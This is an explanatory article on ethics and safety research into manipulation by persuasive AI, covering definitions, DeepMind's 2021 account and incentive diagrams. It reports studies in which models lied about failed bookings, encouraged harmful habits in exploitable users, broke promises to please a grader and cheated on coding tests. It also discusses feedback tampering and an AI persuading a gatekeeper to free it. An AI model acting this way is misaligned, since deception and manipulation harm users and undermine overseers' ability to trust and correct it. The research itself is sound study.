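# Joint ethics and safety research on harms from persuasive generative AI

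## What ethics researchers and safety researchers mean by manipulation

Persuasive generative AI refers to chatbots and similar systems whose output changes what people believe or do. Most of them run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Their influence can be welcome, as when a chatbot coaches someone through giving up smoking, but it can also do harm. Since 2021, researchers, many of them at AI companies, have tried to distinguish the harmful kind from the beneficial kind. Much of their work concerns what counts as manipulation, which they approach from two traditions. Ethics researchers start from people's autonomy, dignity and social position, and ask whom a technology wrongs and who is responsible. Safety researchers, also called alignment researchers, start from an AI system's capabilities and the goals it acquires in training,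 and ask how its behaviour could depart from what people want.

### One sale, two sets of questions

In an invented but realistic exchange, a woman asks a shopping assistant for a novel to read on holiday and mentions a thriller she enjoyed. The assistant offers five books. It calls one unforgettable and explains at length why it suits her taste. It describes two others in one generic line each, and warns that some readers find the last two slow. She chooses the book it called unforgettable. The seller had told the assistant to promote that book, and nothing in the reply was plainly false.

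In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) staged scenes of this kind with 2,012 regular readers of e-books and five leading models. They randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4 percent chose one, roughly the share expected by chance. The figure was 26.8 percent with a chatbot that merely showed the sponsored books first, and 61.2 percent with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Only 22.3 percent of that last group reported noticing any bias. Demonstrably false praise was rare. The tactics most closely associated with a sale were caveats about the rival books and flat descriptions of them, but this is only a correlation because the models chose their own tactics.

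An ethics researcher asks whether the woman knew that someone was steering her, whether she could easily have found out, and who owes her an explanation. A safety researcher asks what the assistant's instructions and training rewarded, whether it would have behaved the same way with no instructions, and whether a test before release would have caught the behavior.

### Hidden influence and autonomy

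The ethics account of manipulation that AI researchers cite most readily comes from work on advertising and social media. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, compare manipulation with related kinds of influence, using the example of a car-dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, which means more commission. This is rational persuasion, because she gives the staff reasons they can weigh. She can threaten their jobs, which is coercion, because it leaves them one acceptable option. If she makes that threat without the power to sack anyone, she deceives them, because she causes a false belief. Staff who are given an argument or a threat ordinarily understand what is happening to them. On this account, manipulation is influence that works because the target doesn't understand what is happening.

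Researchers use the word "persuasion" differently. Susser and colleagues use it only for rational persuasion. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, use it for any influence on belief or action that a person can in theory resist, which includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Calling a model persuasive can therefore be praise or a warning, depending on the paper.

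Two examples show how much Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation depends on the influence being hidden. In the first, you should not drink, and your friends keep putting excellent martinis in front of you until you give in. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation. You saw what your friends were doing and could take it into account, so either you could not resist the temptation, which is coercion, or you acted on a bad reason. In the second, your friends know you want to drink less, and they quietly post articles about alcohol and weight gain where you will see them. You stay sober, as you wished, but they have manipulated you, because you acted on their plan while thinking it was yours.

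Strictly, then, only hiddenness makes an influence manipulative. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness in someone's decision-making, such as a cognitive bias or a moment of insecurity, and targeting one particular person's weaknesses makes the manipulation worse. The shorter definition in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a companion article by the same three philosophers, includes the exploitation of weaknesses, and El-Sayed and colleagues quote this version. Susser and colleagues also require that the manipulator intend the hiddenness and that the attempt succeed. Success is hard to prove from outside, so they focus on manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

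They explain why this is wrong, even if the target ends up better off, by appealing to personal autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. Autonomy requires competence at deliberating and the ability to endorse one's reasons as one's own. A person need only be able to give a rough account of why she acted, if asked; she doesn't have to be coldly rational or constantly examine herself. The woman with the holiday novel would say that it matched her taste, but her account would leave out the seller's instruction, which strongly influenced her choice.

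Some researchers dispute the link between manipulation and loss of autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that a manipulator normally relies on the target to make a choice, and so does not take the choice away. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. This objection has some force against research on AI, because an experiment that records which book people chose does not measure their autonomy.

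### Three theories of what manipulation is

Defining manipulation as hidden influence is one position in a larger debate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts most accounts of manipulation into three rough groups.

On one family of accounts, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. The textbook example is a subliminal message to drink Coke, assuming that such messages work, which they probably don't. "Bypassing" is hard to define. If it means that no deliberation takes place, hardly any everyday manipulation qualifies, because even the victim of a guilt trip deliberates. If it means any non-rational influence, then a gruesome photograph in an anti-smoking campaign counts as manipulation, and so does dressing up for a job interview. Susser and colleagues hold a version of this view in which the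 target is unaware of the influence.

Others treat manipulation as trickery, by which they mean inducing a faulty state of mind. In Shakespeare's play, Iago manipulates Othello by leading him into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. Excessive guilt and misplaced attention also count as faulty states. Nagging is a problem for this view, because a teenager who asks forty times for a new phone can manipulate a parent without tricking them.

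The third family of accounts sees manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which easily explains nagging. In one example, a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will displease the doctor. The patient remains unconvinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. These accounts do not explain Iago's manipulation of Othello, and most of their defenders claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

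Noggle himself has recently proposed that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Other philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, and a few think no definition will cover every case. The shopping assistant fits trickery best. It applied no pressure, and the woman did think about her choice. But for reasons unrelated to the books' quality, it led her to focus on the merits of one book and the supposed faults of two others, and to pass over the remaining two.

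### How training can reward influence

Philosophers usually discuss manipulators who are people with plans, whereas safety researchers came to the subject through the way developers train language models. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's replies, and training makes replies like the approved ones more likely. The developer wants good answers, but the process measures approval, so a wrong answer that convinces the judge gets the same reward as a correct one. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. As a possible everyday example, they mention the confident tone in which models give wrong answers, which may have fooled the raters.

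This can happen without a plan. The model produces varied replies, some of them flattering or false. Some judges approve of those, so training makes them more common, and the next round starts from there. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) demonstrates this in simulation. The researchers took a small, safety-trained model and trained it on thumbs up and thumbs down from language models simulating users. In one setting, the model was a booking assistant whose booking tool failed. Users could not see the tool and reacted badly to news of the error. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a poor idea anyway. In another setting, modelled on therapy, only some users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when these users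 were 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage their habits, while behaving properly with everyone else.

The researchers designed those users to be exploitable, so the result shows that a model will find such a weakness during training if it exists, but not how often real people have one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot already in public use, offers some evidence from practice. It reports that people tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are concentrated. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped training directly on that signal and kept it only as one score for ranking candidate replies.

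Sales can serve as a training signal in the same way as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the choices of simulated customers who compared sales pitches. After the fuller of two training methods, one model won about 56 percent of contests against its untrained version, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose slightly in absolute terms, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. In the other model, misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.27 percent while sales barely moved, which fits poorly with the idea that dishonesty increases sales. Misrepresentation rose in both models even though they had instructions to stay truthful.

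Safety researchers also inherited an older worry, that an AI could talk its way past its restrictions. Early writers on AI risk discussed keeping a dangerous AI harmless by sealing it off, with only a human operator to read its text. The operator was the obvious weak point. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of those writers, played the confined AI in two private text conversations, and both volunteers agreed to let it out, though they had expected to keep it in. He did not publish the transcripts, so the episode is more anecdote than evidence. For this strand of safety research, a sound argument that wins over the operator is as dangerous as a trick, so the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, on which the ethics tradition depends, matters much less.

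### Why companies employed both

Ethics researchers and safety researchers came to the companies by separate routes. The founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, took the dangers of very capable AI seriously, and the laboratory built up a technical safety group early on. It opened a unit for ethics and society in 2017, as its work began to affect the public. Both groups then began to study chatbots. A company that trains a product on people's approval and then sells it to the same public faces safety and ethics questions at once. Commercial pressure makes both more urgent. Salvi and colleagues note that language models cost so much to run that advertising has become an attractive way to pay for them. The two kinds of researcher worked together on the paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, which Daniel Susser co-wrote with a team that included Zachary Kenton and Tom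 Everitt, who both work on the incentives of AI agents.

### Five questions

Much of what such teams had to agree on, or agree to leave open, comes under five questions.

1. Does manipulation require an intention?
2. Does it have to be hidden?
3. Does it have to benefit the manipulator?
4. Does the harm lie in the process or in the outcome?
5. Who is the manipulator: the model, the company or the user?

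The philosophical accounts fit machines worst on the question of intention. Noggle describes software that tests many versions of an app's screen and keeps whichever sells most. It may well settle on designs that anyone would call manipulative if a person had picked them. One could drop the requirement of intention, or keep it and conclude that the software manipulates nobody. Two philosophers take positions in between. Marcia Baron requires only the aim of getting someone to do something, together with recklessness about the means, and Michael Klenk thinks manipulation consists in not caring whether one's influence shows people good reasons. DeepMind's 2021 account, by Kenton and colleagues, leaves intention out. Reading models' written reasoning has not settled the question so far. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models write out their reasoning, some of it read like strategy,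 but most of it was strained justification of whatever training had rewarded.

Experiments suggest that concealing an attempt to influence people makes it weaker. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its purpose, the share of people choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2 to 40.7 percent. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a chatbot covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income for two months. Opinion moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single open conversation. The comparison is a little uneven because the covert chatbot could speak up only when the topic arose without arousing suspicion. The ethical claim is that people cannot guard against influence they do not see, and it does not depend on that influence being strong.

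It is less clear what people have to see for an influence not to be hidden. Salvi and colleagues also ran a version with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, and 55.5 percent of people still chose a sponsored book, a drop too small to be statistically significant. Even with the label, nearly two in three failed to identify which books the chatbot had promoted. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label but didn't let it change how they judged the chatbot's advice. Susser and colleagues would ask whether people's ordinary assumptions about the influence were reliable. Someone who sees a gruesome warning on a cigarette packet knows roughly who put it there and why. If the alcohol lobby had secretly paid for the warning, the influence would be hidden even though the picture is in plain view. By that test, the labelled chatbot is a borderline case.

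Susser and colleagues count the friends who posted articles about alcohol as manipulative, even though the friends gained nothing for themselves. The legal scholar Ryan Calo would worry less about them, because Calo is alarmed by influence combined with divergent interests. For Kenton and colleagues, an AI system manipulates a person only if the person's response benefits the system in some way. For a model, that benefit can hardly be more than a better score on its training objective. This is a weak sense of benefit, but it directs attention to the training objective, where safety researchers expect the problem to start.

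El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm, and what researchers should measure depends on which of the two makes manipulation wrong. If it is the process, the wrong in the book experiment was complete before anyone opened a book. After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as the rest. When they learned what had happened, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. These results suggest little outcome harm, but the experiment had little chance of finding any. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others. A seller promoting worse books would be a harder test.

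That leaves the question of whom to hold responsible. In the book experiment, the researchers, standing in for a retailer, wrote the instruction to persuade, and all five models followed it, with no significant difference between them. In the booking experiment, nobody asked for lies, but the developers chose thumbs up as the reward. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when a system's behaviour surprises them. A user can also be the manipulator, for instance by having a chatbot write a misleading campaign message and sending it unchanged. A retailer can delete an instruction in a minute, but behaviour learned in training is harder to remove. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training data and filtering the data with a second model as judge. Both helped only partly, and the filter sometimes left a subtler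 form of manipulation.

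## DeepMind's 2021 account of manipulation by language agents

In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and four colleagues at DeepMind proposed a definition of manipulation that a machine could meet. They asked how a system that only produces text might come to mislead or pressure people even though nobody wanted it to. They called such systems language agents, and their examples included text predictors such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and programs that learn to play text-based games.

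Four of the six came from safety research. Tom Everitt had surveyed the literature on the safety of very capable AI and studied how agents might tamper with their own rewards. Vladimir Mikulik had co-written a paper on models that acquire goals of their own during training. Geoffrey Irving had proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other, and Zachary Kenton had helped collect cases of AI systems exploiting loopholes in their objectives. The other two, Iason Gabriel and Laura Weidinger, came from ethics. Gabriel has a doctorate in political philosophy, according to MINT Research's profile *Iason Gabriel*. The Gradient Podcast introduced Weidinger as a specialist in AI ethics who had also worked in cognitive science.

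The paper starts with the safety question of how to create an agent that behaves as a human wants, and draws on Gabriel's earlier work to explain what that could mean. "A human" could be one user, a company or all of humanity. "Wants" could refer to people's instructions, the preferences they show in their choices, the preferences they would have if well informed, or their wellbeing. Gabriel leaned towards the values of a society, and doubted that engineers could develop the techniques first and choose the values later. Manipulation shows why the techniques and values are hard to separate, because an agent designed to give people whatever they choose could meet that goal by manipulating their choices.

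### Why text alone can do harm

Most earlier work on AI safety focused on agents that act in the physical world on someone's behalf, such as cleaning robots. One of the field's best-known papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), held that systems that only speak or make recommendations have relatively little potential for harm.

Kenton and colleagues accept that an agent limited to text has fewer ways to take control of its surroundings and is probably easier to control, which they count as a reason to work on aligning such agents first. But text can do harm through the people who read it. In 2020, a group of doctors tested GPT-3 as a chatbot for patients. When asked "Should I kill myself?", it replied "I think you should". Companies can also release software to the public much faster than they can ship robots.

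In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and two co-authors had similarly concluded that a hypothetical "Oracle AI" that does nothing but answer questions would still be dangerous. They assumed it would be at least as intelligent as a human. Kenton and colleagues dropped that assumption, so their analysis also covers the weaker models that already existed.

The paper also covers only unintended harms that result from a designer's mistake. It excludes malicious use, users who misunderstand a system or trust it too much, unequal access and job losses. The shopping assistant that pushed one novel is therefore outside the paper's scope, because it was following the seller's instructions.

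### Three sources of misspecification

Kenton and colleagues trace these unintended harms to misspecification, the gap between what a designer intended and what the designer implemented. They use "specification" broadly to cover the data, the reward, the learning algorithm and any provisions the designer has made for unfamiliar situations.

The training data may be unsuited to the agent's purpose. GPT-3 learned from web text by predicting the last word of a sentence from the words before it. Web pages contain a lot of prejudice and factual error, and a model that predicts them well will reproduce both. OpenAI filtered the text by its similarity to a better collection, but there was some evidence of bias in that collection too. As text written by models spreads online, later models may also train on it, which could reinforce old mistakes. When an agent is trained by reward, the reward may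 not match what the designer wants, or the agent may practise on simulated people with quirks that real people lack. The second concern applies to the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

Even with good data, the training process can reward the wrong thing. The example for language is a question-answering system whose answers affect the events it predicts. Suppose savers trust such a system to tell them whether a bank will fail. If it answers yes, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. The training process then counts the prediction as correct and rewards a self-fulfilling prophecy.

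The remaining source of trouble is distributional shift, which happens when a model meets situations unlike those in its training and the designer has not settled what it should do there. When the programmer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?", it answered as though the question made sense, saying they were "the ideas of a sleep furiously". Another tester found that putting a few examples of suitable replies before the question produced a sensible response to this one and some others, but many nonsense questions still got nonsense answers.

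### A definition of deception from animal signalling

To say when such a mistake has produced deception, Kenton and colleagues used a definition from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki's 2005 book on animal communication. A signal is deceptive if a receiver registers it and responds in a way that benefits the signaller, and if that response would be appropriate were the signal to mean that something is true when it is actually false. A bird that gives an alarm call when no hawk is near, and then eats the food its rivals abandon, meets this definition whatever its mental state.

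The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained is another example. It falsely confirmed a booking and received a thumbs up, which raised its reward. The thumbs up would have been appropriate if the booking had existed.

Kenton and colleagues extend Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception to include silence. Searcy and Nowicki leave out cases where an animal withholds a signal, because biologists have mostly called silence deceptive among animals that cooperate, whereas most studies of signalling concern fights or the choice of mates. People do expect cooperation from an AI system that is supposed to help them, so an assistant that said nothing about the failed booking could be deceptive too. Kenton and colleagues also count white lies, because they would rather know about every untrue statement and think an AI system can usually help someone without making one.

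Kenton and colleagues discuss debate, Irving's proposal, as a way to reduce deception. Two agents argue in front of a human judge, who picks a winner. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that both agents do best by telling the truth. They admit the method could backfire. Any system that gains by convincing people may learn to deceive them, because a simple lie is sometimes easier to believe than a complicated truth. They still prefer agents that can debate, in the hope that what convinces people is usually true.

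### The definition of manipulation

Kenton and colleagues introduce manipulation with an example in which a person wants to do one thing and an agent wants them to do another. The agent might flatter the person, make them feel guilty, undermine their self-esteem, or suggest that their friends would disapprove. It might also make them doubt their own judgement, threaten to stop talking to them, or play on their fears. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that not everyone would call all of these manipulation. For instance, playing on a person's fears may be justified if they are about to do something dangerous.

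Their definition begins with a person who registers something from a language agent and responds to it. The agent's communication is manipulative if the response meets two conditions:

- It benefits the agent.
- It results from at least one of three causes: something bypassed the person's rational deliberation; the person adopted a faulty mental state; or the person was under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not doing what it said.

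The three causes, joined by "or", correspond to the three families of theory that Noggle distinguishes. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't have to choose between the theories, and their definition covers cases that any single theory would miss. But it also takes in cases that each theory wrongly counts as manipulation. For example, a language agent whose words worked like the gruesome picture on a cigarette packet would count as manipulative if the agent also benefited. The definition also leaves "bypassing" unexplained.

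Some of the paper's examples fit its definition awkwardly. When an agent suggests that a person's friends would disapprove, the cost comes from the friends, but the definition requires a cost from the agent. If the friends would not disapprove, the person has a false belief, which counts as a faulty mental state. If they would, and the agent truthfully says so, it is hard to see which cause applies. The part about pressure also sets no upper limit on the cost, so it includes threats so severe that nobody could reasonably resist them. The definition therefore does not separate manipulation from coercion.

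The definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden, so even an open threat can be manipulation, which Susser and colleagues would deny. The attempt must succeed, though, because the definition is about how the person responds. A model whose appeals to guilt influence none of a thousand people has manipulated nobody, which makes the definition awkward for a developer who wants to catch the behaviour before it works.

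### Benefit instead of intent

Philosophers do not usually require that a manipulator benefit, partly because it is often unclear what counts as a benefit to a person. Kenton and colleagues think the requirement suits machines better. An agent's training objective is usually available, so one can check whether a person's response would raise the agent's reward or lower its loss, the measure of error in training. Biologists have to judge whether an animal benefits by the effect on its survival and reproduction, which is much harder to measure.

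They include the condition to separate deception and manipulation from error. A model can say false things for many reasons, including chance, and developers may never eliminate all of them. But developers choose what the model's training rewards, so if it rewards a falsehood, they can change the reward.

The condition also narrows the definition considerably. GPT-3 learned to predict a fixed body of text, so no reader's reaction could lower its loss. By this measure, its dangerous advice to the doctors' patient was an error rather than manipulation. The definition applies most naturally to models that learn from people's reactions. Kenton and colleagues also allow another reading, in which the person's response serves a goal the model itself has acquired. Researchers would have to infer that goal from the model's behavior outside its training conditions.

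An ordinary mistake in a single exchange can also meet the definition of deception. Suppose a model misreads a timetable and wrongly tells a traveller that her train is on time, and she is relieved and gives it a thumbs up. Her response benefits the model and would be appropriate if the train were on time, so the definition applies. Kenton and colleagues say that the benefit condition is meant to pick out behaviour that the objective systematically encourages, but as worded it requires only that the response benefit the agent. Finding out whether the reward explains the behaviour requires looking at many exchanges, or changing the reward and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

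DeepMind's account leaves out intention because nobody knew how to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and it was unclear whether existing systems had intentions. Asking a system would not settle this, because its answer might not be true. The account cites Marcia Baron, who argues that human manipulators need not be aware that they intend to manipulate. It goes further than Baron by not requiring an aim; the relation between a person's response and a training objective is enough.

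### Jokes, stories and plot twists

Kenton and colleagues call it "a notable downside" that their definition also covers harmless entertainment. A story plays on the emotions, a joke may need the listener to briefly believe something false, and a plot twist depends on the audience expecting something else. If a chatbot's reward rises when people enjoy its jokes, a good joke can meet every condition in the definition.

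Kenton and colleagues accept a broad definition because they take what they call a "safety/security mindset". They would rather be aware of all such behaviour, even when it may benefit the person, and decide afterwards whether to do anything about it. For the same reason, they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong. A broad definition is reasonable for flagging replies for a person to review, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. It would be a bad rule for penalising replies in training, where it could teach a model to avoid telling stories. Their use of the word also differs from that of philosophers such as Susser and colleagues, for whom calling an influence manipulative already means that something is wrong with it.

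Kenton and colleagues suggest that some entertainment might not count as manipulation if the agent makes clear that its purpose is to entertain. That seems sensible, but it brings back the idea that openness matters, which the definition leaves out by not mentioning what the person knows about the agent's purpose.

### Tampering with feedback and persuading a gatekeeper

Kenton and colleagues are particularly concerned about two kinds of manipulation. One is feedback tampering, in which an agent influences the person rating it to give higher ratings. Training an agent on approval creates an incentive to do this, and language is well suited to influencing someone's judgement.

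A related failure was already known in 2021. The year before, researchers at OpenAI had trained a model to write summaries, rewarding it according to a second model that imitated human ratings. With enough training, the summaries scored highly with the second model, but people rated them poorly. The summariser had found weaknesses in the model that replaced the human judge, whereas feedback tampering would exploit weaknesses in the human judge.

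The other danger is that an agent persuades a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom, such as access to the internet or control of machinery. Kenton and colleagues cite Armstrong's work on Oracle AI and Yudkowsky's role-plays. Their definition of manipulation covers only part of this danger. Under that definition, an agent that persuades the gatekeeper with a sound argument has not manipulated them, because it has not bypassed their deliberation, put them in a faulty mental state or pressured them.

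Kenton and colleagues offered few remedies. Everitt and others had used causal influence diagrams, which map what affects what as an agent acts, to work out three ways to remove the incentive to tamper with feedback. Some of these methods demanded reasoning that was impractical to build, and others made it harder for users to correct a faulty reward. Raters could mark down manipulative replies, but they won't if the manipulation has worked on them. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggested that someone outside the conversation could rate the replies. Williams and colleagues later tried a similar approach, a filter in which a second model did the rating.

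### Evidence that models learn to please their grader

Feedback tampering requires a model to pursue the approval of whoever scores it and to influence them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about the pursuit of approval. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be any process that scores the model's output.

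This is hard to observe directly because, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the developers and a model that follows the grader do the same things. A model told that the two disagree might not believe it, or might recognise a test. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's grader preferred one style of computer code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same tasks. If the code matched the grader's supposed preference in both cases, the model was following the grader.

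The documents had to describe two authorities with conflicting tastes. In early trials that described only one authority's taste, models often assumed that the others shared it, so a change in style did not show which authority the model was trying to please.

The researchers applied this to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The style choices were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on these choices grew during training, whether it conflicted with the leadership, users or an invented European law. Results changed comparatively little when two of those other authorities conflicted with each other. The grader's influence rose clearly on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some longer ones.

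They then tested honesty instead of style. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
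|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. The opposite belief had a large effect, making the model keep its word in most cases. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a late version that returned 4 when asked for a random odd number alongside a stray note about a grader that rewarded even ones. The researchers chose that example because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

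To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained other models to please one known authority and tested whether the measurement identified that authority. It usually did, though a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also measured a model that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. The grader's influence on its coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

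These results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the models did not always recall the planted beliefs. The grader was also an automated checker of code, so flattery and guilt could not work on it. The o3 versions were willing to deceive a fictional supervisor to satisfy the grader, but they did not manipulate the grader. Williams and colleagues showed the other half of feedback tampering, in which a model influences whoever approves its replies, but their users were simulated, so neither experiment shows a model manipulating real human raters.

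The method helps with the problem of the mistaken timetable. If a model makes a false statement by accident, changing its beliefs about what earns reward should make no difference, so if the statement becomes rarer when the model believes that honesty is rewarded, the expected reward is part of the explanation. This test is closer to what Kenton and colleagues wanted from the benefit condition than a check on whether one reply pleased someone.

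### How DeepMind's catalogue of harms classified manipulation

In December 2021, DeepMind published a much longer report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor et al., 2021). It sorts 21 risks into six areas, from discrimination to environmental damage. Four of the six people who wrote the earlier paper, Weidinger, Gabriel, Kenton and Irving, also worked on this one.

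Weidinger and colleagues discussed manipulation mainly under two of the report's risk areas, rather than in an area of its own. Under malicious uses, a person uses the model to manipulate someone else. For instance, a campaigner could train a model on a voter's past messages, use it to predict how that voter would react to various appeals, and send the one that works best. Under harms from human-computer interaction, the risk arises in conversation with the system itself. In the report's example, a user asks a chatbot what to cook for dinner, and it replies that it depends on their mood and asks how they are feeling. People tell a friendly listener things they would otherwise keep private, and a system could steer the conversation towards such disclosures without their noticing. Weidinger and colleagues labelled both risks as anticipated, meaning that researchers still had to establish how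 likely they were. Both section headings contain the word "manipulation", but the one-page table of all the risks shortens the first to fraud and impersonation scams and the second to exploiting trust to obtain private information.

This arrangement addresses who the manipulator is without defining manipulation. The report's appendix defines language models, language agents (using Kenton and colleagues' definition) and two senses of "bias", but not manipulation. The main text briefly defines deception as a model's output causing a false belief in a user. Weidinger and colleagues cite the earlier paper here and say that deception threatens personal autonomy and may create safety risks, but they omit its condition that the agent must benefit.

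The two definitions classify ordinary mistakes differently. In one of the report's examples, a model says that cars drive on the left in India and on the right in the UK. The claim about the UK is false, and a user who believes it has been deceived in Weidinger and colleagues' sense. For Kenton and colleagues, it would be an error unless the user's response benefited the model. The simpler definition suits a catalogue of harms, because a driver on the wrong side of the road is in equal danger either way. But an engineer deciding whether to change the reward needs to know whether the false claim was an error or deception in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

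The two publications also differ in scope. Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that depend on abilities several years away, and referred readers to Kenton and colleagues, among others, for some of those, so their list omits the persuaded gatekeeper. They mentioned an experiment in which negotiating agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. But they discussed manipulation mostly as something that malicious users do or that misplaced trust makes possible, two subjects that Kenton and colleagues had deliberately set aside.

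## The 2023 four-part account: incentives, intent, covertness and harm

DeepMind's 2021 definition was so broad that it covered even harmless things like a good joke. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues instead described the parts from which someone could build a definition. They worked at universities in Berkeley, Montreal and Cambridge and were close to AI safety research, and they thanked Tom Everitt, among others, for comments. They published the paper at a conference on equity and access in algorithms.

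Carroll and colleagues asked how an AI system might manipulate people without its designers intending it. They considered both chatbots and recommender systems, which pick the posts or videos people see. They found that earlier definitions of manipulation drew on four ideas: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A definition could require all four or only some. They did not choose one, although they thought covertness was probably necessary.

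### Incentives

Kenton and colleagues had suggested that developers could identify a system's incentives by working out from the training objective which behaviours raise its reward. Carroll and colleagues reply that the objective is often not enough. For example, a model trained to predict web text lowers its error by reproducing the manipulative passages in that text, but developers would have to look at the data as well as the objective to discover this.

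They recommend finding incentives with causal influence diagrams, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used in *Agent Incentives* to work out which things an agent benefits from controlling. A diagram has three kinds of node: decisions the system makes, facts about its surroundings, and the utility it is trained to increase. An arrow means that one node causally affects another, and the arrows never form a loop.

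Suppose a chatbot advises people about problems at work, and users score each reply between 0 and 1 for approval. The chatbot can be frank, or it can build dependence by making users doubt their own judgement. A diagram of the first two turns takes four steps:

1. Draw a decision node for each reply.
2. Draw a utility node for each approval score, with an arrow from each reply to its own score.
3. Draw a node for the user's dependence after the first turn. The first reply affects it, so an arrow runs from that reply to dependence.
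4. Dependent users score later replies more highly, so draw an arrow from dependence to the second score.

A path now runs from the first reply, through dependence, to the second score. In Carroll and colleagues' summary, an instrumental control incentive exists wherever there is such a path, meaning that the system can affect its reward through something else, in this case dependence. Everitt and colleagues showed that the arrows must represent causation, because two diagrams can fit the same statistics while only one shows the incentives correctly. For example, if lonely people both depend on chatbots more and give them higher scores, dependence and scores will rise together, but a chatbot would not raise its scores by making anyone more dependent.

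The path shows that a chatbot could score higher by fostering dependence, but whether it does depends on the numbers. For example, a frank chatbot might score 0.70 on every turn, while one that fosters dependence scores 0.60 on the first turn and 0.80 on each turn after that. If training counts a single turn, the frank chatbot scores higher. Over two turns they tie at 1.40. Over ten turns, the frank chatbot scores 10 × 0.70 = 7.0 and the other scores 0.60 + 9 × 0.80 = 7.8. The number of turns counted changes the result even though the users and the possible replies stay the same.

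Carroll and colleagues warn that training a system to optimize over longer periods gives it more opportunity to manipulate. A recommender, for example, cannot addict someone in one step. But optimizing over a short period only prevents manipulation whose reward comes later, so the system can still be rewarded for flattery that wins approval in a single turn.

Developers could remove the incentive by limiting what the system can do or by penalising influence, or they could hide the incentive from the system. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the term "delicate state" for the things a system should have no incentive to control, which could include a person's moods or beliefs. Developers then calculate the training reward as if the system's actions had no effect on that state. In the example, the rise from 0.60 to 0.80 would no longer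 count, so frankness would earn the higher reward over any number of turns.

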